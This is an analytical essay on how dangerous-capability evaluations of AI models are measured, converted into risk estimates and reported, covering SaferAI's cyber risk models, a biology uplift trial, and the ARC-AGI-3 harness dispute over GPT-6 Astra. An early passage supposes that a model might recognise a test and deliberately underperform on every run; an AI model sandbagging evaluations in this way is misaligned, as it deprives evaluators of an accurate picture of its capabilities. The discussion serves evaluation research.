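When the upper limit of the confidence interval is still above the threshold, METR recommends running the tasks again until the whole interval lies below it, with a correction for stopping as soon as the result looks good. Unless that happens, the evaluator should treat the model as above the threshold. Uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, so the developer has a reason to pay for more runs.

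Money is sometimes better spent on elicitation than on more runs. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model produces harmful output in 0.1% of trials or in 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, which barely helps to decide between them. Suppose instead that a skilled tester would get harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If that tester tries once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A clean result on the fixed set would shift the odds that much only if the set contained about 4,400 prompts. The 90% and 10% are invented, but the comparison is a good reason for spending on elicitation before repetition.

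The calculation also assumes that the runs are roughly independent. Kaur points out that a model might recognise the test and deliberately underperform on every run. All its failures would then have the same cause, so further runs would add little evidence.

Another approach is to forecast rare events from the probabilities behind them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a given unwanted behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest probabilities in a sample rose predictably as the number of queries increased, so they could forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method suits a developer who expects billions of different requests. It helps less with a single long attack that a model has never completed, where an evaluator may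 have data from only ten failed runs.

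## Estimating the probability of harm from a score

An evaluator who knows how many attempts an attacker can make still doesn't know how many attackers there are, what else they have to get right or how much damage they would do. A risk model combines these quantities into an estimate of harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, describe one that we can write as

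expected annual harm = N × a × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × D.

N is the number of attackers, a is how many attempts each makes in a year, and D is the damage from a successful attack. Each p is the probability of completing one step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack ten companies a year. Their phishing gets them in 20% of the time. Once in, they install working malware 25% of the time, and with the malware installed they reach the money or data 40% of the time. An attack therefore succeeds 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4), so ten of the 500 attacks succeed each year. If each success costs the victim $5 million, the expected harm is $50 million a year.

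The formula doesn't include an AI model's benchmark score. The score matters only if the model changes one of the quantities in the formula, for example by helping more groups write working malware, and someone has to estimate the size of that change.

A capability threshold is about what a model can do, such as "can write exploits for well-protected systems", while a risk threshold is about the expected harm, such as "adds more than $1 billion to expected annual damage". A model can cross this capability threshold and stay below the risk threshold if few attackers can get access to it, or if defenders fix their systems in time.

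A risk threshold also requires a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk that a developer or regulator will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Murray and colleagues give an example from aviation, where the US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An evaluation cannot supply such a figure, because setting it requires a judgement about how much risk people should have to accept.

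### SaferAI's pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the probability of one step in such a model. In its scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing messages to an S&P 500 company, installs malware, spreads through the network, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The team asked experts only about the malware step. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that step's probability of success without AI at 25%.

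The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five tasks of rising difficulty. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed with the help of a language model if that task were the hardest the model could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, discuss it in one of two panels, and revise it.

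Seven experts answered every question, and the team excluded two who had misunderstood the questions. The averages suggested that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The pilot covered only this step, but the formula gives the effect on expected harm if everything else stays the same. Raising the step's probability from 25% to 30–35% multiplies expected harm by 1.2 to 1.4, so the $50 million in the example becomes $60–70 million. Raising it to 40–65% multiplies expected harm by 1.6 to 2.6, which gives $80–130 million. But a model that helps with malware would probably help with phishing too. If it raised the probability of each of the three steps by a factor of 1.3, expected harm would increase by a factor of 2.2.

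The averages conceal a sharp disagreement. These are the experts' final estimates from the team's published table:

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Exploit a memory error | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Get round input restrictions | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
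| Escape a restricted environment | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Get past a web firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

For the hardest task, the table has three estimates from group A (70%, 70% and 75%) and two from group B (both 38%). All five fall outside the published range of 40% to 65%. That range probably describes uncertainty about the average, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Expected harm rises about threefold with group A's figures and by half with group B's.

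The groups agreed about what the model could do, since the question specified it, but disagreed about how much it would help a criminal. Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a language model effectively. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag tasks won't settle this. They are surely right, because even a perfect score on Cybench wouldn't refute either argument.

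The discussions may account for some of the gap. One expert in group A raised their estimate for the fourth task from 40% to 55% after talking to two colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. In the other group, the same person might well have lowered it. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The experts also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a task once or consistently, which can matter a great deal to an attacker.

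### Nine scenarios and one human panel

In December 2025, SaferAI published a much larger attempt, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and estimates every quantity in the formula. Besides Cybench, it uses BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

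The team used a version of the Delphi method, with the same cycle of estimating, discussing and revising as in the pilot. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Even this required 50 estimates from each expert (ten quantities at five levels of AI capability), each with a lowest and highest plausible value. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

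The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. The resulting distribution of possible annual damage shows both the average and how uncertain the total is.

Estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest increase with this AI. Estimated harm was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

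In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated harm fell. One reason the language model gave was that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The other reason is an artefact of how the estimates work. For quantities such as damage, the team used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. Suppose the most likely ransom without AI is $10 million, with a range of $5 million to $100 million and a mean of about $24 million. If the language model estimates that the most likely ransom with AI is $11 million, with a range of $8 million to $14 million, the mean drops to $11 million even though the most likely ransom has gone up.

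The language model's estimates can be compared with those of human experts in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware involving smaller companies. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these estimates together, the model's and the experts' figures for how much AI increases total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The other eight results depend on the model's estimates, even though those estimates disagreed badly with the experts' in this scenario.

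The human experts may not have been right either. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should usually be less certain, but the correlation between distance from the average and uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's estimate for the case with AI was three times lower than the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline. The models also leave out safeguards and new defences that companies might adopt in response. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and suggests using the estimates to compare risks and find where experts disagree.

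Later work has not settled who should make the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where some participants worried that nobody had properly validated language models as estimators. There was still strong interest in testing them, because few people know both AI and a particular area of risk, and their time is expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) works on a framework for such tests, and notes that language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's in an earlier study.

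Estimating the probability of harm is even harder for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a cyber panel can draw on decades of breach reports and databases of known flaws, while a panel on biological weapons has to reason about attacks that have never happened.

A large expert panel doesn't necessarily help evaluators estimate the probability of harm from a score. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the harm from various AI risks might be over five years. Their answers are useful for deciding which risks deserve attention, but they don't show how likely a model with a particular score is to cause harm.

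### Measuring the uplift instead

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured uplift directly in 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Everyone had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

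The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Because so few people finished, the team also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks in the study. It estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the statistical model is right.

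It would be wrong to report the first result as "AI doesn't help novices make viruses". The groups differed by a single person, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its failure to detect an effect doesn't prove that there is none. It would also be wrong to report the second result as "AI makes novices 40% more successful in the virus lab". The interval around that figure includes the possibility that the models made novices less successful, and the figure is for one task, while making a virus requires several.

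The planned measure is more trustworthy in one respect, because it was chosen before anyone saw the data. But it depends on nine successes, and the pooled analysis uses much more of the data. The upper end of the pooled analysis's range is probably the most useful number in the study. It suggests that the models of the time did not multiply novices' success on a typical task by much more than 2.6.

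Partial credit gives more consistent results. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with AI models than in the group without them, which counts as an early warning for safety.

Experts and professional forecasters had predicted that 12% of the trial's participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were far too high, but the ratio between them, 2.25, is within the trial's margin of error. The result is therefore evidence that the forecasters underestimated how hard the work is, but not strong evidence that they misjudged how much AI helps. A risk model needs both the baseline success rate and the uplift from AI.

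Measurement also has limits. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to set it up or acquire materials, so 5.2% isn't the probability that a novice with a chatbot could make a virus at home. The models tested are now more than a year old. Uplift also varies greatly with the kind of work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of biology tasks done on a computer, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. An evaluator who applied that figure to laboratory work would probably greatly overestimate the danger.

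Larger studies are possible, but their subgroups quickly become small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test of a pre-release model with 527 teams of non-experts. The teams were divided among four domains and three experimental groups. That leaves an average of about 44 teams per group in each domain, fewer than in either half of the biology trial.

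The SaferAI team points out that researchers can't run a realistic trial with state hackers attacking espionage targets, or test a model that doesn't exist yet. Expert estimates will remain necessary for those cases. A sensible approach is to measure the steps that ordinary volunteers can attempt safely and ask experts about the rest.

### How much risk is acceptable

METR's 2024 protocol also sketched how to connect a score to a risk tolerance. In its example, each developer should impose less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its lifetime. METR thought this might require keeping the risk from each of the next few increases in scale below 0.1%, since the risks from ten steps at 0.1% would add up to almost 1%.

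METR did not think it could defend a full mapping from scores to safeguards, but it offered one bound that it considered very conservative. If a model's horizon was below one hour, METR thought that keeping, using or releasing the model, or scaling it up fourfold, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

That bound is now only of historical interest, because it applied only to models with horizons below one hour. GPT-5 had a horizon of more than two hours in 2025, and the lowest of METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol is over 11 hours. METR measured these horizons with a later method, but they are too far above one hour for the change in method to matter. This doesn't mean that these models pose more than a 0.1% risk, but the bound gives no estimate of their risk, so evaluators now need other evidence.

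Developers have mostly avoided stating a tolerance in numbers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the published safety frameworks of 12 companies and found none that expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some put numbers on severity. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes numbers of victims and dollars of damage, and xAI set a figure for misuse of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that probability, nobody can check whether a release was within the company's limits.

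The frameworks were also vague about safeguards. No company set a measurable target, such as keeping the success rate of bypass attempts below 1%. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI or did at the time. They graded the companies against a framework that SaferAI researchers had proposed, so the low overall scores partly reflect SaferAI's view of good practice. But it is easy to check whether a document contains a probability. The assessment dates from late 2025, and some companies have revised their frameworks since.

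### Useful numbers and false precision

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a company might hesitate to estimate the probability of harm. Estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes require debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. A figure such as "0.1% risk of catastrophe" resembles the aviation standard, but AI has nothing like aviation's long record of flights and failures to check it against. Multiplying estimates also compounds their errors, so if each of six quantities is too high by a factor of two, the product is too high by a factor of 64.

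SaferAI replies that words hide the same uncertainty. Two people can agree that a model "significantly" helps attackers while one has a 10% increase in mind and the other a tenfold one. If they gave numbers, they would discover the disagreement, as the two groups in the pilot did. Numerical predictions are also easier to test. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, its makers have to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm can be reconciled with almost any outcome.

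This is a good argument for making estimates, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to enforce a tolerance. Whether they are depends on how far the estimate is from the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1% and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, roughly the gap between SaferAI's human and artificial experts. An estimate of 0.001% would be comfortably within the tolerance, and one of 5% would clearly exceed it. An estimate of 0.05% wouldn't show whether the risk is within the tolerance, because the true risk could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.5%.

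In such a case, a developer should treat the model as over the limit until there is better evidence. Raman and colleagues similarly recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety. Whoever publishes the estimate should give the average, the range and each expert's answer. In the pilot, readers would have learned more from seeing 38% and 70% than from seeing only "40–65%".

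## What non-expert readers learn from a number or a scorecard

Ranges and individual expert answers don't help someone who reads only the headline. Many people who act on evaluations read no further, and they face different decisions. A minister may have to decide whether to warn hospitals about a new model or ask its developer to delay it. A legislator decides which models a law should cover. A company's board decides whether to release a model, or whether to let staff use another developer's. A buyer chooses a model for a particular job. A journalist decides whether a result is news and which figure to put in the headline, and that headline may be all the others see.

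One number is unlikely to serve all of these readers. Only the buyer mainly needs to compare models. The minister needs to know about danger, and the legislator needs a measure that will still mean the same thing in five years.

### For and against a single number

People can remember a single number, compare it with last year's and act on it. They have done all three with METR's time horizon. Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, whom Witkin quotes, called METR's benchmark many people's introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), chief executives have radically changed their companies' strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments. A table of success rates by task type would probably not have had that effect.

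People have drawn some conclusions from the number that it doesn't support. The Star reports that optimists cite the chart as proof that human-level AI is close, while people worried about safety cite it as evidence of coming catastrophe. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can take over or how likely AI is to escape human control.

A single number also leaves out the threat model, so a reader who sees only "1%" will probably assume that an attacker gets one attempt. It doesn't show a model's particular strengths, and it can depend heavily on who computed it. Epoch's general index put GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Astra trails 61.2 to 65.7. A buyer who saw only one of these indices would be more confident about which model is better than a buyer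 who saw both.

Finally, when a number wins customers, developers have an incentive to inflate it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, recalls that Meta denied inflating the scores of its Llama 4 model in 2025, and that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted the company had "fudged" them. Developers can inflate a scorecard too, but they have to raise several numbers instead of one.

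### METR's attempts to prevent misreadings

*Notes on Scientific Communication* (METR, 2025) describes a choice between two extremes. Researchers can stress only the conclusion they think readers should draw, which misleads everyone if the researchers are wrong. Or they can publish exact data and leave the interpretation to readers, in which case "rushed or low-context readers" make predictable mistakes.

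METR had just faced this choice with a randomised trial. Experienced software developers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI tools, although they had expected the tools to make them faster. METR considered presenting the trial mainly as evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps, because the evidence for that was stronger and METR thought the finding more likely to hold in other settings. It still put the slowdown in the main chart's title, because it had measured a real effect that was hard to reconcile with its own findings about how much AI can do. METR expected people to share the chart without the paper, so it also added context to the title and subtitle, such as how experienced the developers were and how many took part.

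METR considered publishing no summary, but then other people would write one with less knowledge and perhaps less care. Instead, it tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper. This rule seems right to me, but it is hard to follow because the one-sentence description has to be accurate for someone who reads nothing else.

Many people took METR's time-horizon result to apply to all tasks, when METR was confident only about software tasks that a program can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR later wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post.

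In January, a clarification from METR (2026), written by one of the main researchers on the study, corrected a longer list of misreadings. For a model with a 50% horizon of five hours, they include the following:

| What a reader may conclude | The correction |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for five hours | Five hours is how long the tasks take a person, and the model is usually much faster |
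| A company can give it any job shorter than five hours | Some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating |
| It is better than a model with a horizon of four and a half hours | The measurement is too imprecise for such a difference to matter |
| It can do five hours of any kind of work | Horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software |
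| A ten-hour horizon would double the work AI can take over | The model might need help half as often but fail in ways that take longer to fix |

Horizon estimates are less precise than most readers would guess. The 95% interval around Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher admits having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The clarification defends the long-run growth rate across many models, which matters more than any one model's exact horizon. A news story about a new model is likely to lead with that model's horizon, which is the less reliable figure.

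Much of this confusion comes from the label, because "a time horizon of five hours" sounds like a length of working time. The longer description "completes about half of software tasks that take a skilled person five hours" prevents most of the misreadings in the table without a separate list of caveats.

### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two scores for it. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models.

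The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized the standard harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move. The standard harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. The adapter keeps the reasoning and condenses long records instead of cutting them off.

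ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting changes the score a lot with the standard harness but barely changes it with the adapter. The two headline scores come from different rows because each is the best result for its harness. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting.

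Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as a measure of how models compare under identical conditions, and the 99.9% as a measure of how well a model performs with its developer's own tools. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, use the same two settings. The 99.9% is therefore more informative for someone who will use Astra through those products, and the 62.7% for someone comparing developers. A safety evaluator should pay attention to the higher score, since an attacker will use the best harness available.

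People misjudged Astra's lead when they compared scores from different harnesses. OpenAI opened its announcement by claiming that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, and explained the harness in a footnote to a table further down. The same table lists the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra therefore appears to lead by 92 points, but its lead is 55 points when both models use the standard harness.

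OpenAI knew how much the settings mattered, because in July it had reported that they raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games. If the settings had the same proportional effect on the games used for the official scores, Sol would get about 22% and Astra's lead with the adapter would be about 77 points. Astra is far better than Sol on either comparison, so OpenAI had little need to use the more flattering one.

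Some journalists reported the scores without mentioning the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% in this way. The correction is admirable, but its headline gives the harness too much credit. A harness can't solve a puzzle by itself, and with the same two settings Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games.

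Other reports did better. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* argues that the 99.9% needs a caveat whenever it is quoted, and explains the difference in memory. The headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gave both results on launch day, so lack of space is a weak reason to leave one out. Live Science's later article, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, attributes Astra's record scores to "heavy prompt optimization", but ARC Prize's explanation concerns memory, not prompt tuning.

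The percentage is easy to misread even when the harness is stated. It measures how efficiently the model plays compared with people, not the share of games it finishes. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%, though it can make 62.7% look well below human level. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This doesn't show that Astra beats the average person with the standard harness, because the 62.7% comes from different games and OpenAI benefits from a low human score.

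A score near 100% can also lead readers to think that AI has achieved something much larger than completing a benchmark. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

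Readers could also see different figures depending on when they read OpenAI's announcement. Forlini compared archived copies and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Astra's rate of hallucination (making things up) fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result with the adapter at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at high effort.

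OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. Some changes helped its competitors. But OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that scores are "the maximum at any effort", and the highest of several noisy results will be too high on average. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that developers can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to maximise a score, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revise a score, which would help whether OpenAI was correcting its estimates or maximising its scores.

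### What food labels suggest

Food regulators have faced the same choice between one grade and several ratings, and researchers have tested both on ordinary people. Nutri-Score, a French label now used in several European countries, gives each food a single grade from A to E. Britain's traffic-light label lists calories and rates fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt separately as green, orange or red.

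Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2020), in *Objective understanding of the Nutri-score front-of-pack label by European consumers*, asked 12,391 people in 12 countries to rank three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of five labels. Compared with people who saw a plain list of nutrient amounts, those who saw Nutri-Score's single grade had 3.23 times the odds of a greater improvement in their rankings, and those who saw traffic lights had 1.68 times the odds. A similar study of 814 Moroccan consumers, *Comparison of appropriateness of Nutri-Score and other front-of-pack nutrition labels*, found an odds ratio of 2.48 for the single grade.

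This is strong evidence that a single grade helps people put products in order. But the task made the grade especially useful, because participants had to rank foods by overall quality and the grade directly gives that order. Egnell and colleagues found smaller differences between the labels when they asked people which product they would buy.

A trial in Singapore came closer to real decisions. *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Relative Effectiveness* (Finkelstein, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested the two labels in an online grocery store built for the study, with over 4,000 products. Participants shopped there three times, once with each label and once with neither, in random order. After each order, there was up to a one in three chance that they would have to buy the food. The team analysed data from 147 people. They expected the single grade to work better because it is simpler.

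The single grade and the traffic lights improved the diet quality of orders about equally, by 1.09 and 1.16 points on a 90-point index. The single grade had a clear advantage only when the team measured orders by their average Nutri-Score, which is the grade itself. The traffic lights reduced calories by about 20 per serving and sugar from drinks by 67 grams per order. The single grade had no statistically significant effect on either, though it did reduce saturated fat per order. The team tested many outcomes, so one or two of these effects could be luck, but it makes sense that people improved what the label showed them.

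The Singapore trial also matters because Nutri-Score's originators ran three of the other trials, according to *An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System*, a review of the evidence.

These results suggest giving a single grade to someone who only has to rank AI models, and separate ratings to someone with a particular worry. A minister concerned about attacks on hospitals is more like a shopper counting calories than one looking for a generally healthier pizza, and so would need separate ratings.

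I wouldn't take the comparison with food labels much further. A shopper who misreads a label can choose again next week, but a government that misreads a score may not be able to reverse a model's release. Nutri-Score also applies a published formula to a food's contents, while an AI developer can choose the harness, the effort setting and sometimes the tests. And the Singapore shoppers had to watch a one-minute video explaining the label before each trip that used one, whereas newspaper readers get no such introduction to a time horizon.

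### The context that reports leave out

Even readers who want more detail than the headline result often can't find it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation the team looked for was available. Some of the missing information may be in the original reports but not in the databases the team used, but readers who rely on those databases still won't find it.

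Readers can also rarely check one source against another. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Among the results that several organisations had reported, about half differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. The confusion over ARC-AGI-3 was unusual mainly because ARC Prize published both scores, so anyone could find the explanation.

The team's remedy is a website that traces each score to its source through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to the model's accuracy on the advanced problems in one version of that benchmark. The site marks scores that are reported without settings or come only from the developer, and it has separate views for researchers and policy readers. The team interviewed evaluators, engineers and people in policy roles about which information was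 essential to them. Such interviews help decide what to include, but they don't test whether policy readers draw the right conclusions from the site.

### A report in three layers

METR's rule of accuracy at every length suggests a report that a reader can stop reading at any point without being misled. Suppose an evaluator has tested an invented model, Marlin, with its safeguards off. The first layer is one sentence about the decision:

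"Marlin shouldn't be released yet, because without safeguards it could let amateurs break into weakly protected company networks, and we haven't tested whether it could help them make a virus."

The sentence contains no score, so journalists have no percentage to quote out of context in a headline. It does mention that the biology test is missing. Without that information, a reader might conclude that cyber safeguards alone would make Marlin safe to release.

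The second layer is a short table with one row for each threat model. The limit is the highest chance of success the developer has said it will accept.

| Threat model | Chance with Marlin | Chance without it | Limit | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs attack 100 networks as weak as the test networks and need to enter one | 99% (82% to nearly 100%) | Under 1% | 5% | Over the limit |
| Amateurs get one attempt at a network as well defended as the test bank | No successes seen (up to 14%) | Under 1% | 5% | Not ruled out |
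| Novices try to make a known virus in a laboratory | Not tested | Not tested | 1% | Not ruled out |

The third layer holds the full results. Marlin succeeded in three of 60 runs on weak networks, each run on a different network. At $30 a run, the cost was $600 per success. Marlin failed all 20 runs against the simulated bank. This layer also lists the harness, effort setting, token limit, elicitation and any runs the evaluator excluded, and includes the record of every run.

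The number of attempts is the most important field in the table. If the report gave only the success rate, a journalist could truthfully write that Marlin fails 95% of the time, and most readers would find that reassuring. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts at that rate has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The range also helps prevent a misreading for the bank, where "0%" alone would look like proof that Marlin can't do it. The full results can add that another 39 failures in a row would bring the upper end below 5%, which shows the board what it would get by paying for more tests. Writing "not tested" helps too, because a reader could easily mistake an empty cell for a zero.

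Including the chance without Marlin keeps readers from blaming the model for danger that already exists. Stating the limit keeps readers from supplying their own and shows that somebody chose the limit. The words "as weak as the test networks" are clumsy, but without them the table would present a simulation result as a prediction about real companies.

If the report also compares Marlin with older models, every score in a row should come from the same harness, and the row's label should name it. Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% would then not have appeared in the same row. A dated list of changes on the first page would record revisions like those Forlini found. The developer shouldn't write the opening sentence alone, because people will quote it and the developer wants to release the model.

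An evaluator could test this layout much as researchers tested food labels. One group of officials would get the sentence and the table, and another would get a single overall grade. Both groups would say which of two models is more dangerous in general, and whether either could break into a hospital network like their own. The food trials suggest that officials given the grade would do better on the general question, while those given the sentence and table would do better on the hospital question.
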